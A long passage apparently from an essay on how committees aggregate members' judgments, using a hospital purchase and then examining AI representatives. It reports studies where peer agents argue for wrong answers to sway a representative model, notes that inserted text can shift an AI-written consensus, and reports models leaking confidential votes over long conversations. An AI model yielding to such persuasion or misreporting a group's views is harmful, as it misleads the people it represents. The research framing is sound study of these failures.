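The premise-based procedure does better than the conclusion-based one when that chance exceeds about 37 per cent. The last column illustrates List's objection to judging procedures by one overall figure. A medical test that always comes back negative looks accurate if the disease is rare, though it detects nothing. Similarly, when good systems are rare, a committee that refuses everything is right 91 per cent of the time. List therefore reports separately how often a procedure accepts a true conclusion and how often it rejects a false one.

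*Democracy and Argument* (Rabinowicz and Bovens, 2004) distinguishes reaching the right verdict from reaching it without any mistake on the way. According to the paper, the premise-based procedure is clearly better for the second aim and usually, but not always, more reliable for the verdict alone. In the example, a premise-based committee judges both criteria correctly 76 per cent of the time, whichever criteria the system actually meets. When the system meets exactly one criterion, the committee therefore refuses it for at least one mistaken reason about 13 per cent of the time. The refusal is correct, but the representative could still lead the supplier to fix the wrong problem.

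### Larger committees and better use of the votes

Hartmann, Pigozzi and Sprenger, in *Reliable Methods of Judgment Aggregation*, compare all three procedures by varying *t*, the weight of the decision in the distance calculation. As *t* rises from zero, the result moves from the premise-based procedure through the ordinary distance-based one (*t* = 1) towards a vote on the decision alone. In a very large group, the procedure with weight *t* almost always reaches the right decision if each member's reliability on each premise exceeds

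(√(2*t*² + 2*t* + 1) − 1) / 2*t*.

The threshold for voting on the decision is about 0.62 at *t* = 1 and rises towards 0.71 as *t* grows. The threshold for the premise-based procedure is 0.5. When *t* is large enough, members who are right 70 per cent of the time fall just short of the threshold for voting on the decision, and a large enough committee of them would almost always reject a good system by that vote.

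Hartmann and colleagues find a less clear advantage in small groups. When members are more than about 75 per cent reliable, the three procedures hardly differ. When members are less reliable, the premise-based procedure does better in larger groups and with premises that are likely to be true. In groups of five to fifteen members whose competence is doubtful, the distance-based procedure can do better, because a narrow majority for a false premise often arises by chance.

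Hartmann and colleagues also describe a Bayesian procedure that no other can beat on average, if the committee knows how reliable its members are and how often systems meet each criterion. The procedure uses each vote as evidence to calculate the probability that the system meets both criteria. The committee buys the system if that probability exceeds one half.

If members are right 70 per cent of the time, each vote for a criterion multiplies the odds that the system meets it by 7/3, and each vote against divides them by 7/3. If the odds start even, the hospital's 5 to 2 vote on accuracy gives a probability of 93 per cent, and the 4 to 3 vote on affordability gives 70 per cent. The chance that the system meets both is about 65 per cent, so the hospital should buy. If only 30 per cent of systems meet each criterion, the same votes put the chance of meeting both at 42 per cent, and the hospital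 should refuse.

The calculation uses the vote counts on the two criteria and ignores the votes on the purchase, which add no information under these assumptions. This supports the idea behind the premise-based procedure, but that procedure wastes information by treating a 4 to 3 vote like a 7 to 0 vote. Starting from even odds, the Bayesian procedure differs from the premise-based one only when both criteria pass by 4 to 3. Starting from 30 per cent, the Bayesian procedure requires at least five votes for each criterion.

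The Bayesian procedure can also account for how harmful each mistake would be. If buying a bad system is twice as harmful as missing a good one, the committee should buy only if it is more than two-thirds sure that the system is good, so a probability of 65 per cent is not enough.

The weakness is that the committee has to know how reliable its members are. A representative that treated their votes as guesses would ignore even a unanimous vote, and one that treated them as usually wrong would do the opposite of what they said. The committee could estimate reliability from past votes on systems whose performance is now known. But a hospital learns most about the systems it buys, so it would also need results from other hospitals that bought the ones it refused.

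### When the decision is easier to judge than the reasons

The worked example assumes that members can judge the criteria better than the purchase. List describes cases where the reverse is true. In one, a space agency's experts must judge whether a shuttle is safe, which requires every component to work. If something is wrong, each expert has a better than even chance of noticing a problem but a less than even chance of identifying the faulty part.

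Suppose that 60 per cent of a large panel correctly judge the shuttle unsafe, but their suspicions are spread over ten components. No component has a majority against it, so under the premise-based procedure the panel passes each one and declares the shuttle safe. A majority vote on the shuttle as a whole would give the right answer.

The hospital committee's members may be fairly good at judging whether a system is accurate, but much worse at judging a dozen technical questions about trial design, software and patient groups. Voting on all twelve would give a regulator a fuller explanation, but it could make the decision less reliable. A committee can test its members on both kinds of question using past cases. It should then vote on the kind they judge more accurately, unless it owes someone the more detailed reasons.

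### Shared evidence and a shared AI model

The argument that larger groups are more accurate goes back to Condorcet. If members judge a yes-or-no question independently, and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100% as the group grows. Averages and medians of estimates can work similarly. When about 800 people at an English fair guessed the weight of an ox, the median guess was 1,207 pounds and the true weight was 1,198.

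Dietrich and List extend this result to several connected questions, including numerical ones. Their Theorem 4 concerns the median rule, which on yes-or-no questions is the same as majority voting. It makes three assumptions:

- Members' judgments are independent, given the true answers.
- All members have the same probabilities of giving each answer.
- On every question, each member has a better than even chance of not guessing too high, and a better than even chance of not guessing too low.

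The median rule then becomes more accurate on every question as the group grows, and its chance of being right approaches 1. Contradictions also disappear, because the true answers are consistent with each other. But members who are right 70 per cent of the time about each criterion don't satisfy the last assumption, because when the hospital should buy, each has only a 49 per cent chance of recognising it.

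Dietrich and List regard differences in ability as a minor difficulty, since members only need to be competent on average. Independence is a much more serious problem. Members read the same trial, listen to the same sales presentation and talk to each other, so one misleading source can push them all in the same direction.

Their Theorem 5 therefore treats these common influences as part of the situation. Judgments need to be independent only when these influences are held fixed. Members may do badly in some situations as long as they *tend* to be competent, meaning that their reliability is at least as likely to be a given amount above one half as the same amount below it. Larger groups are still at least as accurate as smaller ones, but their accuracy no longer approaches certainty unless members are competent in every situation, because adding members reduces the effect of individual errors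 but not of evidence that misleads everyone.

The same limit applies if all the members ask one AI model whether the diagnostic system is accurate. Say the model is right 80 per cent of the time. Each member has a 70 per cent chance of being right when the model is right, and a 30 per cent chance when it is wrong. The members otherwise judge independently.

| | Members share one model | Fully independent members |
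|---|---|---|
| One member | 62% | 62% |
| Majority of seven | 72% | 75% |
| Majority of a very large group | Approaches 80% | Approaches 100% |

Adding members cannot make the committee more accurate than the model. If all seven copied the model's answers, they would agree on everything, and the discursive dilemma would disappear. A fall in conflicts after a committee starts using AI is therefore poor evidence that its judgments have improved.

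The committee could ask members to record their judgments before consulting the model, or give them different models, which improved accuracy in the experiments by Barrera-Lemarchand and colleagues. To see whether sharing a model matters, the committee can count how often two members make the same mistake on questions with known answers. In the example, two members would both be wrong 17 per cent of the time, compared with 14 per cent if they were independent. Detecting a difference that small would take many questions.

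### Members who lie about their reasons

All these accuracy figures depend on members reporting what they believe, but the premise-based procedure gives some of them a reason not to. At the hospital, either of the two members who object only to the accuracy can stop the purchase by falsely saying that it costs too much, because affordability passed by a single vote. Two of the three members who object to the cost would have to deny the accuracy to stop the purchase, because accuracy passed by a larger majority.

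The lie also makes the record false, so the representative tells the supplier that the system is accurate but too expensive. The supplier may then offer a discount that does nothing to satisfy the member who lied.

List distinguishes outcome-oriented members, who care first about the decision, from reason-oriented members, who care first about getting the committee to accept their view of each premise. Reason-oriented members have no reason to lie under the premise-based procedure, because a false vote on a premise can only move the committee away from their view of it. But outcome-oriented members do best by voting against both criteria if they oppose the purchase and for both if they support it.

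| | Honest votes | Votes if everyone cares only about the purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate? | Yes, 5 to 2 | No, 5 to 2 |
| Affordable? | Yes, 4 to 3 | No, 5 to 2 |
| Premise-based decision | Buy | Do not buy |

List points out that the result is then always the same as in an honest vote on the purchase. The distance-based procedure also gives that result if everyone votes this way. With seven outcome-oriented members who are right 70 per cent of the time, the premise-based procedure would recognise a good system only 48 per cent of the time, down from 76 per cent. At the hospital, no member would believe the official reasons.

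Under the conclusion-based procedure, members have no reason to lie about the purchase, because a false vote can only help the side they oppose. They might still give false reasons afterwards if the representative reports those reasons to the supplier.

### Why honest procedures are hard to find

Dietrich and List's definition of manipulation also covers numerical judgments. A member can manipulate an issue if the committee's answer differs from the member's own and misreporting would move it towards the member's own, whether or not the member wants to do so. By their Theorem 2, any rule that accepts every profile of consistent judgments and offers no opportunity for manipulation must satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity, which they also use in Theorem 1.

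Without independence, an answer to one question can affect the result on another. The distance-based procedure has this weakness too. When three members want to buy, two object only to the cost and two object only to the accuracy, the procedure leads the hospital to buy the system. If one member who objects only to the cost also falsely denies the accuracy, the majority for "accurate" falls from 5–2 to 4–3, the same as the majority against buying. If ties follow the majority on the purchase, the hospital then refuses to buy the system.

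Averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity. Suppose six members' estimates of a system's yearly maintenance cost average €100,000, and the seventh member believes it is €120,000. If the seventh reports honestly, the average is about €103,000. By reporting €240,000 instead, the seventh can raise the average to €120,000. The median would not move, because an estimate already above the median cannot raise it by going higher. Independence and reinforcement monotonicity are necessary but not quite sufficient to prevent manipulation. The median also meets the slightly stricter conditions that are sufficient.

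But the median can give contradictory answers when questions are connected, and Theorem 3 extends this conflict to other rules. On the problems that Theorem 1 covers, including the hospital's, members can manipulate every rule that meets four of that theorem's requirements (universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality). If nobody could manipulate such a rule, it would also have to satisfy the two requirements in Theorem 2, but Theorem 1 shows that no rule satisfies all six.

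A committee can still remove the opportunities for misreporting by using a supermajority rule, at the expense of complete answers, or the unanimity rule, at the expense of neutrality. Sending the conflict back to the members does not help if they revise their judgments with the fallback procedure in mind.

Dietrich and List note that whether members use an opportunity to misreport depends on what they know about each other's votes and how much they value honesty. Keeping the running totals secret helps against a member who would lie only if it were sure to work, but not against one who cares only about blocking the purchase. Under the premise-based procedure, that member can vote against both criteria without knowing the other votes, because doing so never makes a purchase more likely.

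List suggests that public discussion might help more. A member who argues for a false view in front of colleagues risks being caught, and people may think more about the group's interests when they talk face to face. He treats both effects as open questions. Public discussion also adds pressure to conform, so the representative could instead keep votes secret but require evidence for each one.

Researchers could measure strategic voting directly in an experiment by giving each participant private information about two criteria and a personal stake in the decision, then comparing their votes on the criteria with what the information supports. A real committee can look for a rougher sign in its records. If most opponents of purchases reject every criterion, even when the criteria are largely unrelated, they may be voting strategically. At the hospital, each of the five opponents rejected only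 one criterion, which suggests that they voted honestly.

### Whoever chooses the questions

Voting only on the decision protects against lying members, but not against someone who can add grounds for the decision. Cohen describes *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), in which a former coal company challenged a law that made it pay for retired miners' health care. The company argued that the law violated both the Constitution's Takings Clause, which limits the seizure of private property, and its Due Process Clause.

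| Justices | Violates the Takings Clause? | Violates the Due Process Clause? | Unconstitutional? |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Connor and three others | Yes | No | Yes |
| Kennedy | No | Yes | Yes |
| Breyer and three others | No | No | No |
| Majority | No, 5 to 4 | No, 8 to 1 | Yes, 5 to 4 |

On these votes, the company would have lost if it had raised only the takings argument. It won because it added an argument that persuaded one of the nine justices. Cohen shows that the same thing can happen in a case that seems to raise only one issue, because a lawyer or a justice can nearly always ask whether the Court should overrule the governing precedent. He advises lawyers to raise that question more often, even when they have no hope of persuading a majority.

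The hospital's purchasing rule gives some protection by limiting the grounds for buying to accuracy and affordability. Without that limit, the chair could block a purchase that four of the seven members support by adding a third condition, that the system must work with the hospital's existing software. Suppose six members think it will, but the seventh is one of the four supporters. The purchase then fails by 4 votes to 3, even though, for each condition, a majority thinks the system meets it.

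The premise-based procedure would ignore this lone objection, but whoever controls its agenda can still influence the result in other ways, such as splitting "accurate" into questions about separate studies. Under the distance-based procedure, repeating a question in different words gives it more weight. A biased chair can therefore manipulate any of these procedures. An AI representative that writes the questions has the same power, even if it counts every vote correctly.

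A committee can easily check how much the choice of questions affected a particular decision. If members also give their views on the propositions the chair left out, the representative can recalculate the result for each reasonable agenda. If the purchase goes through under all of them, the choice of questions did not decide it. If it goes through under only one, the committee should ask who proposed that agenda and whether they already knew how members would vote.

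### Questions without a known right answer

Dietrich and List's accuracy theorems assume that each question has a true answer that does not depend on what anyone thinks. Whether the system detects at least 95 per cent of tumours is such a question. Whether the hospital can afford it is partly one, since the price either fits the budget or does not. But members who all know the price and the budget could still split 4 to 3 on whether the hospital should cut its physiotherapy service to pay for the system.

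A reliability of 70 per cent has no agreed meaning for that disagreement. Some philosophers hold that questions of value have correct answers too, but even they have no undisputed list of past answers to score a committee against. The hospital cannot use a theorem about accuracy to choose a procedure here. The remaining arguments concern fairness, who bears the burden, and what the committee owes to people outside it.

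Misreporting is also harder to detect when it concerns values. Colleagues can check a claim that maintenance costs €240,000 a year, but they cannot easily show that a member has overstated how much they value physiotherapy. Requiring evidence therefore works better for facts than for values.

The committee can separate forecasts from choices by rewording its agenda. It could replace the question of whether the system is affordable with two questions, first what the system will cost over five years and then how much the hospital should be willing to spend. It can check members' cost forecasts against later bills. The spending limit is a choice, and the committee should make it before members see the supplier's price, so that they cannot tell which limit would produce the decision they want.

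## How faithfully language models combine and report members' views

The hospital committee can choose a procedure, word its agenda and fix a spending limit in advance, but its AI representative still has to follow them. A language model that reads the seven members' messages might apply the committee's rule to their judgments, or it might blend their views into something that only sounds balanced, and one email will rarely show which it did. For example, the model might tell the supplier that the committee was impressed by the system's accuracy but finds it too expensive and will not go ahead. The distance-based procedure requires this answer, but a model might give the same answer under any procedure because it sounds tactful.

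### Consensus statements that miss the majority

When nobody gives a model a rule for combining opinions, its statements often depart from the majority view. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero took opinions that groups of about five people in the UK had written for the Habermas Machine experiments. Each question was about whether something should happen, so people could agree, disagree or be unsure. A small classifier labelled each opinion, and a majority rule turned the labels into a group position. The classifier then labelled the AI-written consensus statement.

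About 56 per cent of the Habermas Machine's statements did not match the majority position. For three small general-purpose models, the figure ranged from 56 to 63 per cent.

The models were following their prompt, which asked them to help people find a consensus view and did not mention majorities. A statement written to find common ground in a group split 3 to 2 may well be ambiguous. The classifier may also have made mistakes, since its 98 per cent accuracy was measured on individual opinions rather than consensus statements. Even so, a committee that tells a model only to "represent us" has not given it a rule for combining members' views, and should not assume that it will report what most members think.

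Gudiño-Rosero also found that small models did badly at the counting that majority rule requires, and trained one to list every participant's stance and work out the majority before writing. A frontier model can easily count seven votes, but it may not do so when it writes for a group. A correct final statement doesn't prove that it counted, because a model can learn a shortcut to the expected answer. A participant can also shift an AI-written consensus by inserting text meant to influence the model.

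### Minority views in large summaries

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) measured what AI summaries leave out. The researchers collected written opinions from 3,000 people in the United States, 300 on each of ten questions. Five models summarised samples of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated one of the summaries on how well it reflected that opinion and on how informative, neutral and suitable for policymakers it was. The researchers call the resulting dataset DeliberationBank.

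They then trained a small model on these ratings to predict how a person with a given opinion would rate a given summary, and used it to score summaries written by 18 language models. Overall scores ranged only from 0.55 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1. Summaries improved as the number of opinions rose from 10 to about 100, but not beyond that.

To study minority views, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions and asked people whether they thought their view differed from most Americans'. Every model's summaries represented those who said yes less well than everyone else. The gap was as large as 0.08 on tariffs and about 0.02 on how AI had changed people's lives. One point on the raters' five-point scale corresponds to 0.125, so the larger gap is about two thirds of a point.

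People may be wrong about whether they are in a minority, so the researchers also used software to find unusual opinions. It picked out mostly different people, but the summaries under-represented them too. Across all ten questions, the average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for groups of the same size chosen at random.

These gaps are consistent but modest, and the trained model used to measure them is an imperfect judge. Its scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's ratings, while the best general-purpose model in the same comparison reached 0.20.

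A committee of seven gives a model much less to read, so the model may omit less. But a small omission can matter more when majorities conflict. Suppose a summary left out the two hospital committee members who object only to the system's accuracy. The other five agree that the system is accurate, and a 3 to 2 majority of them considers it too expensive and opposes buying it. These majorities are consistent, so readers of the summary wouldn't know that the full committee's majorities conflict.

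An abstract of *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also mentions bias from the order of the opinions as a risk, but the full paper's test did not find it. When two models summarised 500 and 1,000 comments, an opinion's place in the list had no consistent effect on how well the summary represented it. Order did matter when Gudiño-Rosero had older models predict which of two policies a Brazilian voter would prefer. In some cases, swapping the two policies left the prediction unchanged less than 70 per cent of the time. A committee should therefore still test whether reordering the members' messages or the options changes its representative's answers.

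### Party statements and the factions behind them

A summary can also fail a whole group of members who share a view. Gudiño-Rosero measured this with AI agents for 138 Swiss lawmakers from six parties. Each agent drew on its lawmaker's speeches, votes and documents from 2003 to 2023. The agents stated positions, in line with their lawmakers' recorded votes, on each of twelve legislative projects that later went to a popular vote. Another model then drafted a joint statement for each party and revised it over five rounds in response to the agents' criticism.

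The measure of success was coverage, which works as follows:

1. Software groups a party's lawmakers into factions according to how they voted in parliament.
2. Each agent writes a one-sentence verdict on how well the statement represents its lawmaker.
3. Software compares the verdict with five reference sentences, from strong disagreement to strong agreement, and converts it into a rating from 1 to 5.
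4. The statement covers a faction if the faction's average rating is at least 3.75.
5. Coverage is the number of covered factions divided by the total number of factions.

Each faction counts equally, so a statement cannot score well by satisfying only one large group. If a party has factions of five, four, two and two lawmakers, a statement that covers only the two largest has a coverage of 0.5.

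Gudiño-Rosero compared each party's AI-written statement with the party's official press release on the same project. The table counts the projects on which the AI-written statement had clearly higher coverage after five rounds. In the last column, a model rated the texts based on the lawmakers' speeches on these projects, without using the agents' records.

| Party | Ratings by the lawmakers' agents | Ratings based on speeches |
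|---|---|---|
| Social Democrats | 10 of 12 | 7 of 9 |
| Greens | 9 of 12 | 7 of 8 |
| The Centre | 9 of 10 | 6 of 7 |
| The Liberals | 9 of 10 | 3 of 7 |
| Swiss People's Party | 7 of 11 | 5 of 8 |
| Evangelical People's Party | 3 of 7 | 1 of 3 |

On a proposed climate fund, for example, the Centre's press release and the AI-written statement both opposed the plan because of its cost. The AI-written statement added worries about pressure on cantons and households, but left out the press release's point about existing spending on biodiversity.

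No lawmaker rated any of these texts. The agents that rated the AI-written statements had also supplied the positions behind them and criticised the drafts, which gave those statements an advantage over the press releases. The agents may also have misjudged their lawmakers' views. The agents' ratings of press releases correlated at 0.68 with the speech-based ratings for the Social Democrats, but only at 0.25 for the Centre and 0.22 for the Swiss People's Party. Press releases also have a different purpose, since a party may want to persuade voters and appear united.

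A statement could score 1 on coverage without telling the supplier whether the hospital will buy. If it praised the system and acknowledged both objections, it might satisfy all three of the committee's factions. Gudiño-Rosero notes that working minority concerns into a single voice can also hide the disagreement from voters.

### Following explicit rules for several users

Models can also be tested on rules that someone states outright. Yang and colleagues did this with Muses-Bench, a set of three tests for assistants with several users, which they ran on 26 models. In their formulation, the assistant maximises a weighted sum of the users' utilities, and each test fixes the weights and rules in advance:

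- Instruction following: users with different levels of authority send requests, some of which conflict. The model must choose which to accept, giving priority to higher authority, and then carry them out.
- Access control: the model guards confidential information, such as a salary database. It must answer authorised users and refuse everyone else, including people who falsely claim permission.
- Meeting coordination: the model must find a time that suits every required participant, asking for any availability it does not yet know.

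The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models.

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting information | Serving authorised users | Arranging meetings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude-Sonnet-5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
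| GPT-5.2 | 57.1 | 82.5 | 100.0 | 61.2 | 59.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

Even strong models were less reliable when users' requests conflicted. GPT-5.6-Sol carried out compatible requests correctly 94.2 per cent of the time, but conflicting ones only 86.8 per cent of the time. GLM-5.3's accuracy fell less, from 94.2 to 91.2 per cent.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models follow a stated rule about authority or their own assumptions about who matters. They gave the highest authority to people with junior job titles and told four models that authority depended on responsibility for the task, not on title. Three models did as well as before, but Claude-Sonnet-4.5's accuracy fell from 70.3 to 63.6 per cent, which suggests that it relied partly on seniority. A representative that did the same might give the hospital's chief physician more than one vote.

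Models often became worse at protecting confidential information as conversations went on. Claude-Sonnet-5's score for this fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth. GPT-5.6-Sol hardly ever disclosed anything it should not have, but it also failed to serve many authorised users. A supplier may exchange emails with the hospital for months, so a representative that keeps members' individual votes confidential in its first reply might reveal them by its tenth.

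Keeping track of several people was itself a large part of the difficulty. The four models that Yang and colleagues tested successfully arranged meetings 15 to 32 percentage points more often when one organiser spoke for everyone and had all the calendars, even though the participants' constraints were the same.

Muses-Bench tests whether models comply with explicit policies. Yang and colleagues leave the general problem of combining people's preferences to future work. No member of the hospital committee outranks another, so a model could do well on all three tests and still have no sound way to combine the seven members' judgments.

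### When arguments count for more than votes

A representative may give some people's words more weight even if it treats everyone as equal in rank. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, studied a representative AI agent that read replies from five other agents before answering questions that each had one correct answer. The researchers told some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer.

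Most models resisted one or two misleading peers but not a majority. On science and engineering questions, GPT-4o was right 54 per cent of the time when all its peers were trying to answer correctly. Its accuracy fell to 41 per cent when three of its five peers argued for a wrong answer and to 20 per cent when all five did. The reasoning model o4-mini showed a similar pattern.

The length of an argument also affected accuracy. Ko and colleagues had a single peer defend a wrong answer in arguments ranging from one sentence to three paragraphs. On questions about people where the text contained the answer, the longest version reduced the accuracy of one mid-sized model, Qwen2.5 14B, by about 10 percentage points. In another example, a small model sided with one peer that used a more capable model rather than with four peers that had the right answer.

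Following the majority is a mistake when a system is judged on accuracy, but it can be correct when the system is meant to report what the committee thinks. The effects of length and skill are harder to justify in a committee's representative. If a member who writes three paragraphs has more influence than one who writes a sentence, the result changes when the two swap judgments, which violates anonymity. The models in this study are several generations old, so a committee should test its own model by lengthening one member's message without changing the judgments in it.

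### A test with contradictory majorities

None of the studies described here tests how a model resolves inconsistent majorities. The hospital's agenda is small enough to test thoroughly. Seven people can divide among the four consistent positions in 120 ways, ignoring who holds which position, and the majorities are inconsistent in ten of these. Researchers could write each member's position as a short message, give a model all seven messages and the purchasing rule, and ask it the supplier's three questions. They could then repeat the test with different instructions.

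| Instruction to the model | Correct answers for the hospital's votes |
|---|---|
| Represent the committee, with no procedure stated | None fixed in advance, since this shows what the model does by default |
| Use the premise-based procedure | Accurate, affordable, buy |
| Use the conclusion-based procedure | Do not buy, with no position on accuracy or cost |
| Use the distance-based procedure | Accurate, not affordable, do not buy |
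| Require five votes out of seven | Accurate, do not buy, with no position on cost |

A model that blends views in its own way would give similar answers whatever instruction it received. To find out what it does by default, researchers could compare its answers with each procedure's across all ten conflicting divisions. In one especially informative division, three members want to buy the system, two object only to the cost and two object only to the accuracy. The distance-based procedure then leads to a purchase, but a direct vote does not.

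Two controls would help explain any errors. In the first, the model would receive a table of votes instead of the messages. If it applied the rule correctly to the table but not to the messages, the errors would come from misreading the messages. In the second, the researchers would use the 110 divisions with consistent majorities, so inconsistent majorities could not explain any contradictions in the model's answers.

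The researchers should also vary details that ought not to affect the answers, such as the order and length of the messages, the members' job titles, and whether the supplier asks its questions in one conversation or three. They should replace the diagnostic system with an invented product in some runs, in case the model is already biased about hospital purchases. They should repeat each run too. If the same judgments and instruction produce different answers on different days, the model is not applying an aggregation rule in the theorems' sense.

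### Dividing the work between model and software

A committee can choose how much to leave to the model, so it does not have to wait for such a test. In one design, the model reads the members' messages, combines them and answers the supplier. In the other, the model turns each member's message into judgments on fixed propositions, and the members confirm them. Ordinary software then applies the committee's rule, and the model writes an email giving the result.

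In *Generative Social Choice*, Fish, Gölz and colleagues similarly divide the work between a language model and an algorithm. The model answers two kinds of query: how well a given statement represents a given person, and which new statement would best represent a given group. The algorithm chooses the queries and determines how to use the answers. The researchers first prove what the algorithm guarantees if every answer is correct, then test how well a real model answers.

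Their algorithm selects several statements, each meant to represent an equal share of the participants. It repeatedly looks for a statement that a large enough group would rate highly, adds it to the list and removes that group from consideration. Given correct answers to its queries, it offers a guarantee to every group large enough to deserve a statement. If some single statement would represent all the group's members at least to a certain level, at least one member is assigned a statement that reaches that level. In a pilot on abortion policy, the system wrote five statements from 100 US residents' opinions. In a second sample of 100 people, 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

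Three such statements could describe the hospital committee's three groups, but the supplier couldn't learn from them whether the hospital will buy. To settle that, the software has to apply one of the procedures for reaching a single position. The table compares the errors that remain with each design.

| Step | The model does everything | Members confirm and software applies the rule |
|---|---|---|
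| Reading members' messages | A mistake may go unnoticed | Members can correct mistakes, but may confirm without reading |
| Filling gaps | The model may guess a missing judgment | The member has to supply it |
| Applying the rule | The model may blend views or favour some members | The software applies the rule exactly, even to faulty judgments |
| Answering the supplier | The model may claim more than the committee decided | The same risk remains, but there is a record to check against |
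| Choosing and wording propositions | The choices may stay hidden | The choices are visible, but may still be biased |

Confirmation matters because small reading errors can add up. Suppose a model reads each judgment correctly 98 per cent of the time, and its errors are independent. It would read all 14 judgments, seven on accuracy and seven on affordability, correctly about 75 per cent of the time (0.98¹⁴). Most errors would not change a result, but affordability passed by only one vote, so the model would report the wrong majority there about 7 per cent of the time. Under the premise-based procedure, that mistake would change the decision from buying to not buying.

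The software can also check each member's judgments against the purchasing rule. If a member's message implies that the system is accurate and affordable but that the hospital should not buy it, the software can prompt the member to reconsider before the committee's result is worked out. A model that does everything might resolve the contradiction without telling anyone.

Giving the model clearer instructions is an easier alternative, but the evidence for it is mixed. Yang and colleagues added a verified list of users' authority and an explicit procedure for resolving conflicts to their instruction-following test. One model's accuracy rose by 7 percentage points, another's fell by 6, and the other two showed no clear change. In a separate trial with two models, they removed all lower-authority requests from the input. One model improved by 15 points, but the other did not improve, perhaps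 because the removed requests contained useful context.

Software can protect confidential votes more reliably than instructions to the model can. Yang and colleagues argue for checking permissions outside the model. The hospital could go further and give the model that writes to the supplier only the committee's position, without the members' names or votes. The model could not then reveal an individual vote, however long the correspondence lasted.

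The strongest argument for leaving more to the model is that yes-or-no propositions lose information. Fish and colleagues point out that voters in the 2016 Brexit referendum could not choose a compromise that was not on the ballot, even if it might have had more support. A model might infer from the messages that two members who object to the cost would accept a lower price. This is a good reason to let the model suggest new propositions, but the members can still vote on them and the software can still count the votes.

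### Choosing and wording the propositions

Having members confirm their judgments and counting them correctly doesn't help much if the propositions themselves are wrong. Suppose all four members who call the system affordable have the purchase price in mind, and one of them doubts that the hospital can also pay for maintenance. "The hospital can pay the purchase price" then passes by 4 to 3, but "The hospital can pay for the system over five years" fails by 4 to 3. Under the premise-based procedure, the hospital buys the system with the first wording and refuses it with the second, even though no member has changed their mind and each could honestly confirm their judgment on either wording.

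A model can just as easily get the link between the propositions wrong. Suppose the committee has agreed that the hospital should buy a system if and only if it is accurate and affordable, but a member writes "only if". Taken literally, this makes the two criteria necessary but not sufficient, and the committee's majorities no longer conflict. If the model records "only if" as the rule, the software will wrongly report that the committee's position is consistent.

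A model that draws up the agenda from members' messages may also split a proposition in two or list it twice in different words, and either can change the committee's decision without anyone intending it.

The members should therefore approve the exact propositions and the purchasing rule before they vote. The model can help them spot mistakes by showing an example of each possible combination of answers and the purchasing decision it would lead to. The committee could also ask a second model, or a person who has not seen the first draft, to write another version of the propositions and rule. If members' judgments on the two versions lead to different decisions, the committee should agree on the meaning it intends before the representative answers the supplier.

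The same applies when the supplier asks something new, such as whether the hospital would lease the system for a year. The model can draft a proposition about the lease and suggest how it relates to the existing ones. It should then send both to the members for approval, because someone who considers the purchase too expensive might consider a lease affordable, and no earlier vote settles that.

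## What the representative should disclose about dissent, and to whom

Suppose the hospital committee uses the distance-based procedure with equal weights on all three propositions. Its AI representative must then reject the system as accurate but too expensive, although four of the seven members think the hospital can afford it. The members who dissent from the committee's official position on cost are therefore the majority, whereas dissenters in most committees are the members who lost a vote.

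### Five things the representative could disclose

| Item | In the hospital's case |
|---|---|
| The rule | Distance-based, equal weights, ties follow the majority on the purchase |
| The vote on each proposition | Accurate, 5 to 2; affordable, 4 to 3; against buying, 5 to 2 |
| The overridden majority | Four members think the hospital can afford the system |
| Whether another procedure would reverse the decision | Yes, the premise-based procedure leads to a purchase |
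| Dissenters' reasons, with or without names | For example, why two members doubt the accuracy |

A supplier that knows the rule and the committee's position still cannot tell that the committee overrode a majority. The representative would send the same email if most members did find the system accurate but too expensive, as they do in 4,096 of the 16,384 possible profiles.

The vote totals reveal much more. Anyone who has them can see which majority the committee overrode and work out the result under another procedure. They can also infer which judgments members held together. The two members who want to buy must accept both criteria, so the other three who find the system accurate must object to its cost, and the other two who find it affordable must doubt its accuracy. Even without names, colleagues in a committee of seven can often guess who holds which view.

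Someone also has to decide which reasons to publish. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes using a rule that others can check to choose which arguments voters see. In its example, a city asks residents whether to extend its night buses, and the number of people who endorse each argument is public. The most popular objections are that the subsidy competes with school repairs (39 endorsements) and that demand is low (28). Only two people endorse the objection that the new rosters would breach the drivers' rest agreement. A summary of the two most popular objections would omit this one, even though it might be enough to stop the plan. A committee of seven has few enough reasons to record them all.

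### The case for openness and the case for a single voice

Supporters of openness want outsiders to be able to check a committee's work. In *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving*, Boixel and Endriss (2020) imagine a committee that runs a professional society's election. Most delegates had no say in choosing the voting rule, and some distrust it, so the committee publishes every ballot without names to let anyone recalculate the result.

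Disclosing dissent also helps people decide how far to rely on a statement. A neighbouring hospital with a similar budget might drop the system after hearing that this committee found it unaffordable, but it might decide differently if it knew that four of the seven members thought the system was affordable. Those four members also have a complaint, since the representative is telling people that their committee holds a view they voted against. Outvoted judges can address the same problem by publishing a dissent.

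Defenders of a single voice reply that members may hide their doubts, or stick to a view they no longer believe, if outsiders will read the record. They also worry about authority. Another American judge, Learned Hand, complained in 1958 that open disagreement destroys the "monolithic solidarity" on which a court's authority largely depends.

The hospital also has a commercial reason for secrecy. If just one of the three members who object to the cost came to accept the price, that member would also favour the purchase. The margin for "affordable" would rise from 1 to 3, the margin against buying would fall from 3 to 1, and the distance-based procedure would lead to a purchase. A supplier that knew this could offer the smallest discount that would win over the least reluctant of the three. Li and Shi (2026), in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, count it as a failure of loyalty if an agent even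 hints that its client is flexible.

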